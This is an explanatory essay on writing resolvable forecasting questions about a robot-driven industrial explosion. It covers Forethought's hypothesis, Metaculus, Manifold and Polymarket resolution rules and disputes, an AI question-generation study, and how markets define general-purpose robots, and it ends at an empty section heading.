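# Turning claims about a robot economy into forecasting questions that can be resolved

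## The robot economy claim and the parts of a forecasting question

The industrial explosion is a hypothesised period of runaway growth in which automated factories build robots and more factories, which then build more of both. It would show up in the number of machines and the quantity of goods, so it is a natural subject for forecasting platforms, which are websites where people put probabilities on future events and are later scored on their accuracy. But "robot", "automated" and "begun" can each mean several things, and a platform has to choose one meaning for each before it can score forecasts. Researchers call this operationalization, which means replacing a vague claim with observations that an outsider could check.

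### Robots that make robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, sets out the hypothesis step by step. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They start from the better-known idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that can do AI research speed up their own improvement. They expect an industrial explosion to begin later and run more slowly, because physical tasks are more varied than cognitive ones, data on how people do them is expensive to gather, and robots take longer to copy than software. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, manufacturing millions of them would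 take years.

The note divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work but AI systems tell them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones and get advice in real time, while other AI systems plan whole factories. Forethought guesses that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a total gain of roughly tenfold. This gain happens only once, because human bodies can only work so fast.

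The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories. Robots take over one task after another until machines can do every physical job in the economy, including making more machines. No single robot copies itself. Instead, a whole array of factories makes the parts for the machines that make the parts. The authors expect many early robots to look like people, because most equipment today suits human hands, but they expect other shapes to dominate later. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. The reasoning is that small objects are quicker to make than large ones.

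The hypothesis's claim about speed is the closest to being measurable. The robot stock is the number of robots in working use at one moment, and its doubling time is how long it would take to double at its current growth rate. The latest doubling took six years. Forethought estimates, by two methods, that the doubling time would be about one year with today's hardware and unlimited AI labour to run it.

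One estimate compares the physical capital in US manufacturing, about $5.4 trillion in 2022, with the $2.6 trillion of value the sector produced that year (the note prints billions, evidently a slip). Capital that produces half its own value every year would reproduce itself in about two years. The authors shorten this to a year or less, mainly because they think AI management could raise productivity by a factor of two to four. The other estimate starts from how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories as well lengthens the estimate to one or two years, and replacing engineers and managers with cheap AI labour brings it back to about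 one.

Both routes are very rough. US manufacturing's output includes food and cars, and only some of it is equipment that makes more equipment. The appendix also ends with a looser figure than the main text, "a few years, rather than months or decades". Growth would then accelerate as robots got cheaper to make, and the stock might double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. The proposed ceiling is a doubling every few days or weeks, based on the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats. The paper adds that one kind of physical capital could hold everything else back if its cost fell more slowly than that of robots.

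The onset of the explosion, the point at which robot-driven industrial growth has begun, has no natural date, so anyone writing a question about it has to choose one. Forethought counts all three stages as part of the explosion, so by its account the explosion would begin as soon as AI-directed workers raised output, before any robot had built another. But the feedback loop central to the hypothesis, in which robots build more robots, starts only with the robot factories, and Forethought expects those to emerge gradually, as people do a shrinking share of the work.

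### The parts of a question

Here is a short question, invented for illustration:

> *Will factories worldwide install more than one million industrial robots in 2030?*
>
> Resolution criteria: This question resolves Yes if the International Federation of Robotics, in the first edition of its *World Robotics* report to cover 2030, reports that more than 1,000,000 industrial robots were installed worldwide that year. It resolves No if the figure is 1,000,000 or lower.
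>
> Fine print: "Industrial robot" means whatever the Federation counts as one in that edition. Later revisions do not count. If the Federation has published no figure by 30 June 2032, administrators will annul the question.
>
> The question opens on 1 November 2026, closes on 31 August 2031 and is expected to resolve on 31 October 2031.

A forecasting question's title is the part most people will read. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from Metaculus, one of the main forecasting platforms, warns against titles that mislead readers about when and how a question might resolve.

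The resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine when the platform resolves a question and what the answer is. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret them differently, one will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. The accompanying background material is there to help forecasters, and administrators normally ignore it when they resolve the question.

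Fine print holds the details that would clutter the main text, especially unusual cases. In the invented question, it defines an industrial robot by whatever definition the Federation uses. This prevents most disputes, but if the Federation began to count humanoids in 2029, the question's meaning would change while people were forecasting on it.

The Federation's report is the resolution source, the publication named in the question as evidence for its answer. Sources sometimes disappear or change their methods. By default, Metaculus administrators replace an unavailable source with the nearest equivalent they can find, but a question's text can include a different rule, as the invented question's does. Annulment means closing a question without an answer, so forecasts on it don't count for or against anyone.

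The dates are easy to confuse. Forecasters cannot change their forecasts after the closing date. The resolution date is when the platform expects to know the answer, and it is often a non-binding guess. The question's text must separately state the period it covers, which is 2030 in this example. Forecasting on the example runs until August 2031, eight months after that period ends, because Metaculus recommends closing a question that depends on a scheduled data release just before the release.

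Metaculus also suggests the clairvoyance test, a check from the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event had happened. The invented question passes because she would only need to look up a number. "Will the industrial explosion begin before 2035?" fails because she might see inside every factory on Earth and still have to ask what "begin" meant. When a question fails, the guidelines suggest asking several narrow questions that together address the theme. Their example is American decline, which they split into the country's rank by GDP, the dollar's place as a reserve currency and the size of the public debt.

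A narrow question can miss the point of the original claim. A million new industrial robots could all go into car plants that employ as many people as they do now, and the invented question would resolve Yes without any robot having built another. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that the more precisely a writer specifies the criteria, the likelier a serious mismatch between the question people care about and the rules that settle it. For the robot economy, that is at least as big a worry as vagueness.

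### Who decides the answer

Metaculus users give probabilities directly, either for a Yes or spread over a range of dates or numbers. The community forecast is the median of their predictions, with extra weight on recent ones. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. They resolve it as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover how to treat them. Neither resolution counts towards anyone's score, so both are annulment in the broad sense.

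Metaculus turns away a question that would take its administrators more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless the question seems important enough. A question that required inspecting several factories would need that exemption. For questions it rates among the most important one per cent, Metaculus may appoint a Resolution Council, a named person or group whose judgement settles the answer.

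Manifold is a prediction market where people trade shares in outcomes using a play currency called mana. A Yes share pays one mana if the market resolves Yes and nothing if it resolves No, so a price of 0.75 mana can be read as a 75% probability. A market's creator usually resolves it and may use their own judgement, including by resolving to a percentage between Yes and No. Creators can also bet in their own markets.

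Moderators step in when a market's creator has disappeared or got the answer clearly wrong. Under Manifold's guidance, moderators leave the creator's reading alone if it is defensible, even weakly. If the creator doesn't respond and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must all agree on a reading. Otherwise the market resolves to "N/A", which annuls it. Traders then get their mana back, and Manifold takes away any profit they made by selling early.

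This looseness allows questions that Metaculus would refuse. A Manifold user could ask whether the industrial explosion will have begun by 2035 and resolve the question by their own judgment. The price would then be a forecast of that person's opinion in 2035, not of what happens in factories. Such a forecast may be useful if the creator is well informed and still around. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, markets that nobody could ever resolve, or that could resolve only one way, may lose their ranking and subsidy.

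### Why an unresolved question teaches nothing

A single forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, so forecasters have to be judged over many questions, by checking whether events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. An annulled question adds no score to that record. Its forecasts are also hard to use before it is annulled. If half the users take "automated factory" to mean no workers on the night shift and the other half take it to mean no workers at all, their median is not the probability of either.

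A question that can end only in Yes or annulment is worse still, because it rewards dishonesty. Platforms try to use scoring rules that are "proper", which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. The logarithmic rule shows how this works. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster privately believes and *q* the one she enters. Her expected score is

*p* · ln(*q*) + (1 − *p*) · ln(1 − *q*),

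which is highest at *q* = *p*. Now suppose the platform annuls the question in every case where the answer would have been No. The second term drops out, and *p* · ln(*q*) is highest at *q* = 1 whatever she believes. Someone who thinks the event has a 5% chance does best by entering 99% or more. Metaculus warns against such questions for this reason. Robot questions run into the problem easily, since it is much simpler to confirm that some factory somewhere ran without workers than to confirm that none did.

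A question can fail to resolve even when it asks for a plain number from a respected source. In 2026, Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae*, a list of one prolific author's questions, included an annulled question about the World Bank's June price for liquid sulphur, on which 57 people had forecast.

### The Epoch AI Robotics series

The same author posted the announcement of the main current set of questions on this subject. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, released the set with Metaculus in April 2026 to accompany Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). Metaculus lists ten questions in the series, which matches the ten robotics questions on the page of the author who posted the announcement.

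Three of the questions ask when robots will be able to build IKEA furniture, a personal computer and a small house on their own. Four are about the use of robots, covering their spread through American households, 5,000 four-legged robots in a war zone, a million unmanned ground vehicles deployed by Russian or Ukrainian forces in one year, and the yearly peak in drone deliveries. The other three are about the robotics industry, covering a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing, the number of robotics companies worth over $100 billion, and Chinese manufacturers' share of the world's high-precision reducers (the gears between a robot's motors and its joints).

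Few people have answered the questions so far, with between 11 and 62 forecasters each in October 2026, according to Metaculus. The community gave the four-legged robots a 40% chance before 2031 and the ground vehicles 25%, and it expected Chinese firms to hold 67.3% of reducer shipments by the end of 2030. With so few forecasters, the forecasts move easily. The forecast date for the computer question was 13 August 2030 in the June 2026 copy of Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, and by October it had moved six months earlier with only four more people taking part.

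Judging by the titles, none of the ten questions is about how many robots the world makes in a year, automated factories, or the onset itself. The reducer question comes closest to production, since Denain and Rivière estimate that the existing supply of reducers caps output at roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. They mostly leave robots that build robots for later analysis, and expect that loop to matter only once many capable machines are at work.

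## Why forecasting questions fail to resolve

A question about robot production or automated factories, the subjects missing from the Epoch series, is useful only if it is resolvable. A question is resolvable if two informed people who read its criteria and the evidence would give the same answer. That takes criteria with only one reasonable reading and evidence that both people can see. The second requirement makes resolvability stricter than the clairvoyance test. A clairvoyant could count the workers on a private factory's night shift, but outsiders can't know the number until somebody publishes it.

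### Problems with the wording

Undefined terms cause the most familiar disputes. In 2025, traders on the prediction market Polymarket bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the dispute that followed when he wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. Some traders called the outfit a suit, and others objected that it wasn't a matching set or that he had no tie. Polymarket leaves such disputes to a vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA, who decided on No.

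Ordinary words can be just as ambiguous. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* includes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to tighten the terms after the bet had been made. Metaculus tells question writers to define their terms, even if doing so seems pedantic, and to add examples of what counts.

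A question's title can also be broader than its criteria. The question can still be resolved, but it misleads anyone who reads only the title. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* points to a debt market on Kalshi where the headline and the criteria didn't match and many traders lost money. Kalshi later edited the page to highlight the problem. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes checking whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. It also advises cutting any complicating detail that doesn't make the question more insightful.

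Some thresholds, read loosely, have already been met when a question opens. A writer who wants to know when AI will be good at fiction might ask when a computer program will first publish a book of it. Someone could answer 1984, the year of *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of stories, poems and imagined conversations credited to a program called Racter. Much of it is close to nonsense, and it probably wouldn't have found a publisher if a person had written it. Questions about the first time something happens are especially prone to this problem, because one stunt anywhere in the world can meet the threshold.

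Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" and "spurious resolutions" among common failures, and Metaculus asks writers to imagine borderline cases and state how each should resolve. Writers can also apply the draft criteria to the present day and see whether anything already qualifies. Inflation alone also pushes sums of money towards a threshold, so Metaculus generally prefers inflation-adjusted amounts in questions that run for ten years or more.

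Even a careful question writer won't foresee every possible outcome. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), a study of arbitrage on Polymarket, describes a market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship. Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners, but Polymarket's system could mark only one outcome as true. A sentence in the question about shared titles would have covered this case.

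### Problems with the evidence

A precisely worded question can still fail to resolve because nobody publishes the evidence. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new grants from a road-safety programme on its website between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A visitor in January can see the current list and the date of the last update, but not when each grant appeared. One AI model resolved the question just because the update fell within the period. A more careful model concluded that nobody could check, but with different instructions it found old copies of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive.

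The more attention an event would have drawn, the easier it is to confirm that it didn't happen. If the US had attacked Greenland, everyone would have heard, so a lack of news is enough to resolve the question. But a lack of news doesn't show whether the US Treasury added five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, so somebody has to search the list. Metaculus recommends using numbers that a reliable public source publishes regularly, which avoids these problems when such numbers exist.

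Evidence can also arrive too late. Strategy, a company known for hoarding bitcoin, sold some in the last week of May 2026 and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket had a contract on whether it would sell any by 31 May. According to Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero*, a student named Hunter Guo saw the disclosure and bought thousands of Yes shares while trading was still open. Polymarket then added a note that the news had to be public by the deadline, and Guo lost $35,000. On Metaculus, the sale would probably have counted, because administrators assume that a question is about the true answer and not about what one source had published, unless the question's author stresses otherwise.

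A question can also fail to resolve because its source stops publishing the data. S&P Global (2026) announced in July that it would stop publishing a contract price for Middle East sulphur in September. Any question tied to that price would have needed another source. Metaculus tells writers to name fallback sources in advance for such cases. Its guidance has no specific rule for revised figures, so writers have to state whether the first or latest release counts.

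A question can also fail while its data series is still running. Metaculus lists a community forecast of $656 per metric ton for the annulled question about the World Bank's sulphur price, which is the price at Tampa, Florida, but gives no reason for the annulment. The most likely explanation is that buyers and sellers had already fixed the answer, leaving nothing to forecast. Tampa prices come from quarterly contracts, and Argus Media's *Tampa 3Q liquid sulphur price hits record $705/lt* (2026) gives the second-quarter price as $655 per long ton. If the World Bank reports the contract price, June's figure was known as soon as the parties signed.

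This is an inference, but a later question supports it. That question covered the whole third quarter and resolved at 705, exactly the new contract figure. The units also look doubtful. A long ton is 1.6% heavier than a metric ton, so $705 per long ton is about $694 per metric ton, yet Metaculus lists the result as $705 per metric ton. Writers who tie a question to a published number need to know how the publisher arrives at it.

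Clauses about causes are harder to repair. Metaculus' checklist gives an example of a poor question, which is whether any US federal body would conclude before June 2022 that COVID-19 originated in a laboratory in Hubei. No single observation would establish the cause of a pandemic, so the writer relied on the government's judgement. But officials under pressure tend to choose vague words, and forecasters then argue over whether those words amount to a conclusion. Metaculus advises writers to rely on concrete actions or information, and to take it as a sign to drop the question if they can't. Claims about robot-driven growth have the same problem, because output can grow for several reasons at once.

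Some questions fail to resolve because their conditions depend on things nobody can observe. Metaculus gives the example of whether an AI will show a goal that its human creators did not supply. Two people could watch the same behavior and disagree about the AI's goals or where they came from. The remedy is to ask about something observable. For example, Metaculus prefers a question about the United States' score in the 2050 edition of the *Freedom in the World* report to one about when the country will collapse.

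### How often questions fail

The most detailed estimate comes from Bosse and colleagues at the AI company FutureSearch, whose project produced the road-grants question. They built a pipeline of language-model agents that search the web, write forecasting questions and later resolve them. They started with 2,500 "seeds", texts meant to suggest a subject. Of these, 1,800 were news articles found through GDELT, a database of world events, and 200 were news articles from Media Cloud. The other 500 were written explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. One agent researched each seed and proposed one to seven rough questions, 14,073 in total, and another gave each question precise criteria.

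Separate agents then checked every draft. One judged whether better research would lead to better forecasts, and another judged whether the wording was unambiguous. A question had to receive "great", the top of four grades, from both. Another agent assessed whether an AI could resolve the question automatically, and the question passed only if the answer was "very certainly yes". The last agent made a quick forecast to catch trivial questions, but the team kept those with forecasts below 2% or above 98% because there were so few. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the drafts. All were meant to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025.

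Expert forecasters from outside the company rated 149 of the questions. An AI agent had already given the questions' wording the highest grade. The forecasters accepted 75.2% (the paper prints this as 122 questions, but 75.2% of 149 is 112). They rejected 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting, and 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise unlikely to resolve.

Another expert then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and decided that three should be annulled. One depended on data that the US government stopped collecting during a shutdown. For the other two, the sources named in the criteria did not publish the data needed. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9% of their questions need annulment, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. The calculation adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the sample, giving (3 + 1) / (100 + 2). They compare their estimate with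 a historical rate of about 8% for human-written questions on Metaculus, but cite no source for that rate.

This is weak evidence that the machines write better questions than people do. Although the interval only just includes 8%, the two sets of questions are very different. The pipeline's questions all ran for about three months or less, and the agents had selected them for being easy to resolve automatically. Metaculus hosts questions that stay open for decades, which leaves far more time for sources to disappear and for words to change meaning. Most questions about the robot economy also stay open that long.

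The automated resolver also gave a rough measure of how resolvable the questions were. Two copies of the same model, given identical instructions, disagreed on 70 of 1,499 questions, or nearly 5%. Some of the disagreement came from careless searching, since the model tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. It also rarely annulled questions. The full system, which used a different model to settle disagreements, annulled five of the 1,499, while the human expert would have annulled three out of 100. Platforms that let AI systems resolve their questions may therefore report very few annulments even if their questions are no better.

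### Disputes on Polymarket

Polymarket's records count disputes, not failures to resolve. Once an event seems to be over, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. The proposal stands if nobody challenges it. A challenge can send the question to a vote of UMA token holders, weighted by how many tokens each holds.

Wen and colleagues found disputes in 558 of the 140,582 events on Polymarket by October 2025, or about 0.4%. A company spokeswoman, quoted in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, said that 0.2% of contracts lead to a vote. UMA's *What is a prediction market dispute* gives a rate of 1.67% for more than 22,000 proposed outcomes across several platforms. The denominators differ, and Polymarket's includes many markets with mechanical answers, such as cryptocurrency prices. None of these rates is a good guide to questions about new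 technology.

More than half of the disputes that reach a vote are about timing. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. Voters decided that the proposed resolution had come too early in 53.9% of them, settled on Yes or No in another 44%, and chose "Unknown" in only 2%.

That last figure probably understates how many markets were ambiguous, because voters have reasons to pick an answer. UMA fines those who vote with the minority, which encourages voters to guess what the others will choose. Some voters also have bets on the outcome. Mint reported that in nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had a position in the disputed market. Voters can also settle a market wrongly when the facts are clear. Liu and colleagues cite a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with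 the US before April 2025. Voters chose Yes, although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement.

Kalshi settles disputes itself, so it has no comparable votes to count, but its questions have the same wording problems. *It's Not On The House* (Adams, 2026) describes about $57 million of trading on platforms including Kalshi and Polymarket over whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the background of the half-time show, without a microphone.

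Disputes over how a question should resolve seem hard to predict from its rules. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones, and the models told them apart with 40% to 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that disputes come mainly from events in the world, such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation, and that the quality of the wording is not decisive.

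The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. If half of all disputes arise because somebody proposed an answer too soon, reading the rules would not predict those disputes. The models may also have been bad at noticing loose wording. A better test would leave out disputes over premature proposals and check whether the rest are concentrated in questions with undefined terms.

### Fixing a question after it opens

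Polymarket and Kalshi both issue "clarifications" to contracts that people are already trading, like the note that cost Guo his money. Polymarket's spokeswoman told Mint that these keep outcomes consistent with the stated terms and the intended meaning. Critics say they change the rules of a bet after people have placed it. Metaculus strongly discourages changes once a question is open, since they could alter what people have already forecast. When a question does change, Metaculus usually notes this in the question's text and comments.

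*Systematizing epistemics*, a post on LessWrong, describes two ways to handle cases that a question's criteria might not cover. Writers can specify all the details at the start, or they can state general principles and a procedure for deciding the details when they come up. Long-running questions need some of the second approach, because nobody in 2026 can list every machine that might count as a robot in 2040. The post also recommends making the intent of a question clear where possible. Whoever resolves the question can then use that intent to decide cases the criteria don't cover.

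## Defining a general-purpose robot by what it can do

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different physical tasks, including new ones, without anyone rebuilding it for each. This is hard to turn into a condition for resolving a question, because nobody can list the new tasks in advance. Question writers instead choose something they can check and hope that only a general robot could do it. Some name a single hard task, while others list household chores and set a maximum failure rate. One Metaculus question sets conditions on the robot's price and how it learns.

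### One hard task

The three building questions in the Epoch AI series test robots by what they can build. As of October 2026, Metaculus users expected robots to be able to assemble IKEA furniture by 21 November 2029, assemble a personal computer by 12 February 2030 and build a small house by August 2032. The furniture and computer questions are about commercially available robots, but the house question is about general-purpose ones. Its title is therefore circular, because someone has to decide which robots are general-purpose before building a house can serve as the test.

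A phrase like "build IKEA furniture" also needs detailed criteria. For its survey of what robots could do in early 2026, Epoch AI chose a piece comparable to the NORDKISA dressing table. The robot may take up to four times as long as an average person, the result must be sound enough for normal use, and the robot must not have trained on that model of furniture. Epoch AI's computer task is easier than the Metaculus title suggests. The components are already in the case, and the robot only has to connect at least three types of cable so that the machine boots. A robot could pass without being able to build a computer from loose parts.

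The furniture task in Manifold's *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* is much wider. Robots on sale must be able to open and build "most Ikea packages meant to be built by one person". The title is stricter than the criteria, because the market's creator also accepts a robot trained specifically for this task that "doesn't even need the printed instructions". The dates also conflict. The title sets the deadline at the start of 2030, but the text is about what robots can do "in 2030", and one clause refers to December of that year. If a robot learned the job in the summer of 2030, the title would imply No and the text Yes. The price was 40% on 4 November 2025, up from 30% three weeks earlier.

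Assembling a Lego set is a more demanding test. Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox a 5,000+ piece Lego set* requires a humanoid to unbox a "previously unreleased" set, read the manual and assemble the whole model in one continuous attempt. Teleoperation (remote control by a person) or programming for that particular set would disqualify the robot. The creator also requires two legs, which excludes wheeled robots even though wheels don't affect whether a robot can follow a manual.

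The headline forecast in March 2026 was 24 June 2034, but the traders put 57% of their probability on dates before 2030. The headline seems to be an average, and a 6% chance of a date after 2050 moves it more than two years later. Only four people had traded, so neither figure is reliable. The standard attached to a task matters at least as much as the task. The October 2025 copy of a Metaculus (2024) page gave 30 March 2027 as the expected date for machines to match a kindergartner at Lego.

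The most widely forecast question that includes a robot task asks when someone will announce the "first general AI system". Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, opened it in January 2020. According to the criteria quoted in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, "or the equivalent", from instructions written for people. It must do so autonomously, but "a single demonstration" is enough. Its developers may equip it with "appropriate actuators", which seems to allow hands built specifically for that kit.

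In October 2025, about 1,800 forecasters expected this question to resolve in June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. The date doesn't show when they expected a system to pass the car test, because the question also requires other tests, including a long adversarial conversation with human judges. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator will judge the system that resolves the Metaculus question not to be general, but the market had only seven traders.

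### Chores and a failure rate

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, wrote a long specification for the Manifold question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*. Before 2030, a robot must be able to do "at least 5 of these complete chores", from a list that includes cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, house plants and pets. It may fail "no more than 5% of the time on average", where a failure is any error that a person would have to fix. It may take up to five times as long as a person, but its results must be at least as good as most people's.

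The word "complete" suggests that Barnett means whole entries in the list, and traders argue on that basis. One thought that ironing was the only part of the laundry entry that robots still lacked, and another replied that polished videos didn't show they could do the rest reliably. The cleaning entry alone names vacuuming, sweeping, mopping, dusting and tidying. If each of those counted as a chore, a good cleaning robot would have done five, which Barnett surely didn't intend. Counting whole entries makes the question much harder than it sounds, because a robot can skip only one of the six and so has to be able to cook or look after pets.

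The price was 67% on 17 January 2025, according to an earlier copy from Manifold, and had fallen to 49% on 16 December. One trader attributed the fall to longer expected timelines in general.

Another specification covers only cooking, but in unfamiliar kitchens. Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* follows a Metaculus question of the same name. It resolves yes if, before 2030, someone credibly demonstrates a robot that cooks in at least three kitchens it "has not seen before during training" and prepares at least twenty non-trivial dishes, with a failure rate of at most 1%. The market probability was 24% on 13 September 2025.

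### A price and a way of learning

Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* requires that the robot be able to learn "new tasks via video" and be "priced under $20,000 USD". Learning from video is closer to the intent of "general-purpose" than any list of chores, because a robot that learned by watching would not need to be rebuilt for new tasks. But almost every phrase in the question can be read strictly or loosely.

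It's unclear, for example, whether the price limit applies to buying a robot or renting one. Neo, a humanoid from the company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months, according to Merritt (2025). The purchase price is a dollar too high, while the minimum rental comes to $2,994. Other robots are already well under the limit, such as the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, for which Epoch AI gives a price of $13,500. Another company, MindOn, filmed a G1 watering plants, but it poured somewhat randomly, sometimes onto the leaves, and spilled water on the floor. It's also unclear whose price counts when one company sells a cheap body and another provides the software that learns.

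The phrase "via video" is even less precise. On a strict reading, the robot watches a person do something new and then does it. GEN-1.5, a robot model that Generalist AI announced in August 2026, comes fairly close. According to *Watch Once, Learn Fast* (Harvey, 2026), the model sees one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and attempts the task immediately, with no retraining. But the demonstration usually includes more than video. According to tbreak, a person records it with handheld grippers or the robot records it itself, and The Rundown AI notes that the standard prompt includes sensor data and a record of the movements. The company also showed separate examples in which the demonstrator used bare hands.

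Even experts sometimes use the loosest reading of "learning via video". In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says that developers get robots to do difficult things with "more video demonstrations". He explains that they make these by having somebody teleoperate the robot through the task hundreds of times. If that counts as learning via video, a large share of today's research robots qualify.

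On 21 July 2026 the community forecast was 74%, with 112 forecasters. Metaculus lists "key factors" beside a question, each marked as raising or lowering the forecast. One factor marked as raising this forecast is "Resolution criteria uncertainties".

It may seem odd that doubt about the wording should push a forecast up. Let *a* be the chance that some robot meets the strict reading in time, *b* the chance that some robot meets the loose reading, and *w* the chance that administrators apply the loose one. The best forecast is then

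(1 − *w*) · *a* + *w* · *b*.

Any robot that meets the strict reading also meets the loose one, so *b* is never smaller than *a*, and uncertainty about which reading applies can only raise the forecast above *a*. If a forecaster puts *a* at 30%, *b* at 95% and *w* at one half, she should enter 62.5%, about twice the chance she gives the strict reading, which is the event she had in mind.

Possible annulment could raise her forecast. If administrators annulled the question whenever a robot met only the loose reading, only clear successes (30%) and clear failures (5%) would be scored, and her best forecast would be 30/35, or about 86%. Someone who sees a forecast of 74% can't tell how much of it reflects belief in cheap robots that learn by watching.

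Some of it probably is. The Metaculus forecast had been 45% on 24 October 2025, and 1X announced preorders for Neo within a week. In autumn 2025 that forecast was close to those for the other questions with a 2030 deadline, with Barnett's household robot at 49% and the IKEA market at 40%. The cook question, which had the strictest failure limit, had the lowest forecast.

### Hard cases

Most announcements of a new robot skill come as a video, so the first thing to check about a definition is whether one good video could satisfy it. If a robot succeeds in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. A robot that works one time in twenty therefore has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts, and a video of that success could satisfy the model-car clause.

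Long tasks are much harder to fake in this way. If a robot building a 5,000-piece Lego set makes an error it can't repair on a fraction *e* of the pieces, it finishes with probability (1 − *e*)⁵⁰⁰⁰. Even if the company secretly filmed a hundred attempts, it would need *e* to be about 0.1% for an even chance of one complete model. A single success would therefore be strong evidence that the robot handles Lego reliably, even though the market's creator accepts a video from the robot's own maker.

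Barnett's 5% limit on failures and the cook question's 1% limit address reliability directly, but testing them takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 successes in a row, and for 1% the tester needs 299. Twenty dishes are too few, since a robot that ruins 5% of its dishes would still cook twenty without a mistake 36% of the time. Barnett accepts "independent reviews, testimonials, or high-quality case studies", and few of those would include a count. He also reserves the right to use his own judgement, so in practice he will probably decide by his impression of whether the robot is reliable.

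Hidden teleoperation is hard to rule out because a video doesn't show who is controlling the robot. Epoch AI judged that 1X's demonstration of Neo watering plants didn't appear autonomous. Barnett requires the robot to "autonomously navigate and operate" in homes, and counts errors that need human intervention. But a remote worker who takes over at a difficult moment may prevent an error that would otherwise have counted. The creator of the IKEA market wrote seven bullet points on what counts as being for sale, but didn't write any on remote control.

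A tester could rule out teleoperation by cutting the robot's network connection, but that would also disable some robots that work without a human operator. For example, Figure, an American maker of humanoids, has connected its robots to OpenAI's models over the internet. A log of every remote command would be fairer, though only the manufacturer could supply it. A clause on teleoperation should apply only to the test itself, because developers commonly use teleoperation to collect training data, and banning that would exclude nearly every robot mentioned here.

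A specialized robot can pass a test meant for general-purpose robots. In 2018, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had a two-armed robot assemble an IKEA chair in 20 minutes and 19 seconds. Fortune (2018) reported that they first gave it instructions for how the pieces fit together. Someone who read only the title of a forecasting question about robots assembling IKEA furniture could argue that this resolved it. Scientific American quoted a researcher at the time who said that one system for IKEA's entire catalogue was still a dream.

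Epoch AI's rule against training on the same model of furniture excludes the 2018 robot, and using an unreleased Lego set makes it almost impossible to practice on that set. Neither requirement excludes a robot that can build only furniture or only Lego, and probably no single task could. Barnett's list is a better test because one robot has to do five unrelated jobs, but the robot's makers could still train it for each job separately because they know the list in advance.

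The last hard case is a capable robot that nobody can buy. It would meet Barnett's criteria, which don't limit the price or require that the robot be on sale, although one trader argued that "a high level of satisfaction among users" implies that the robot can at least be leased. The IKEA market is the strictest on this point. After a trader asked whether a dozen robots sold to billionaires as a publicity stunt would count, the creator added a definition requiring that any adult or ordinary business be able to place a binding order.

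That condition may exclude robots that matter for the robot economy. A company that built excellent robots and kept them for its own factories could start the loop of robots building robots without selling any. Amazon already does something similar on a small scale, using its Vulcan arm to pick and stow items at close to human speed in its own warehouses. Household skills may not be needed either, since Epoch AI found that robots do best where people can design the surroundings for them, which is much easier in a factory than in a home.

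### The Humanoid Olympics

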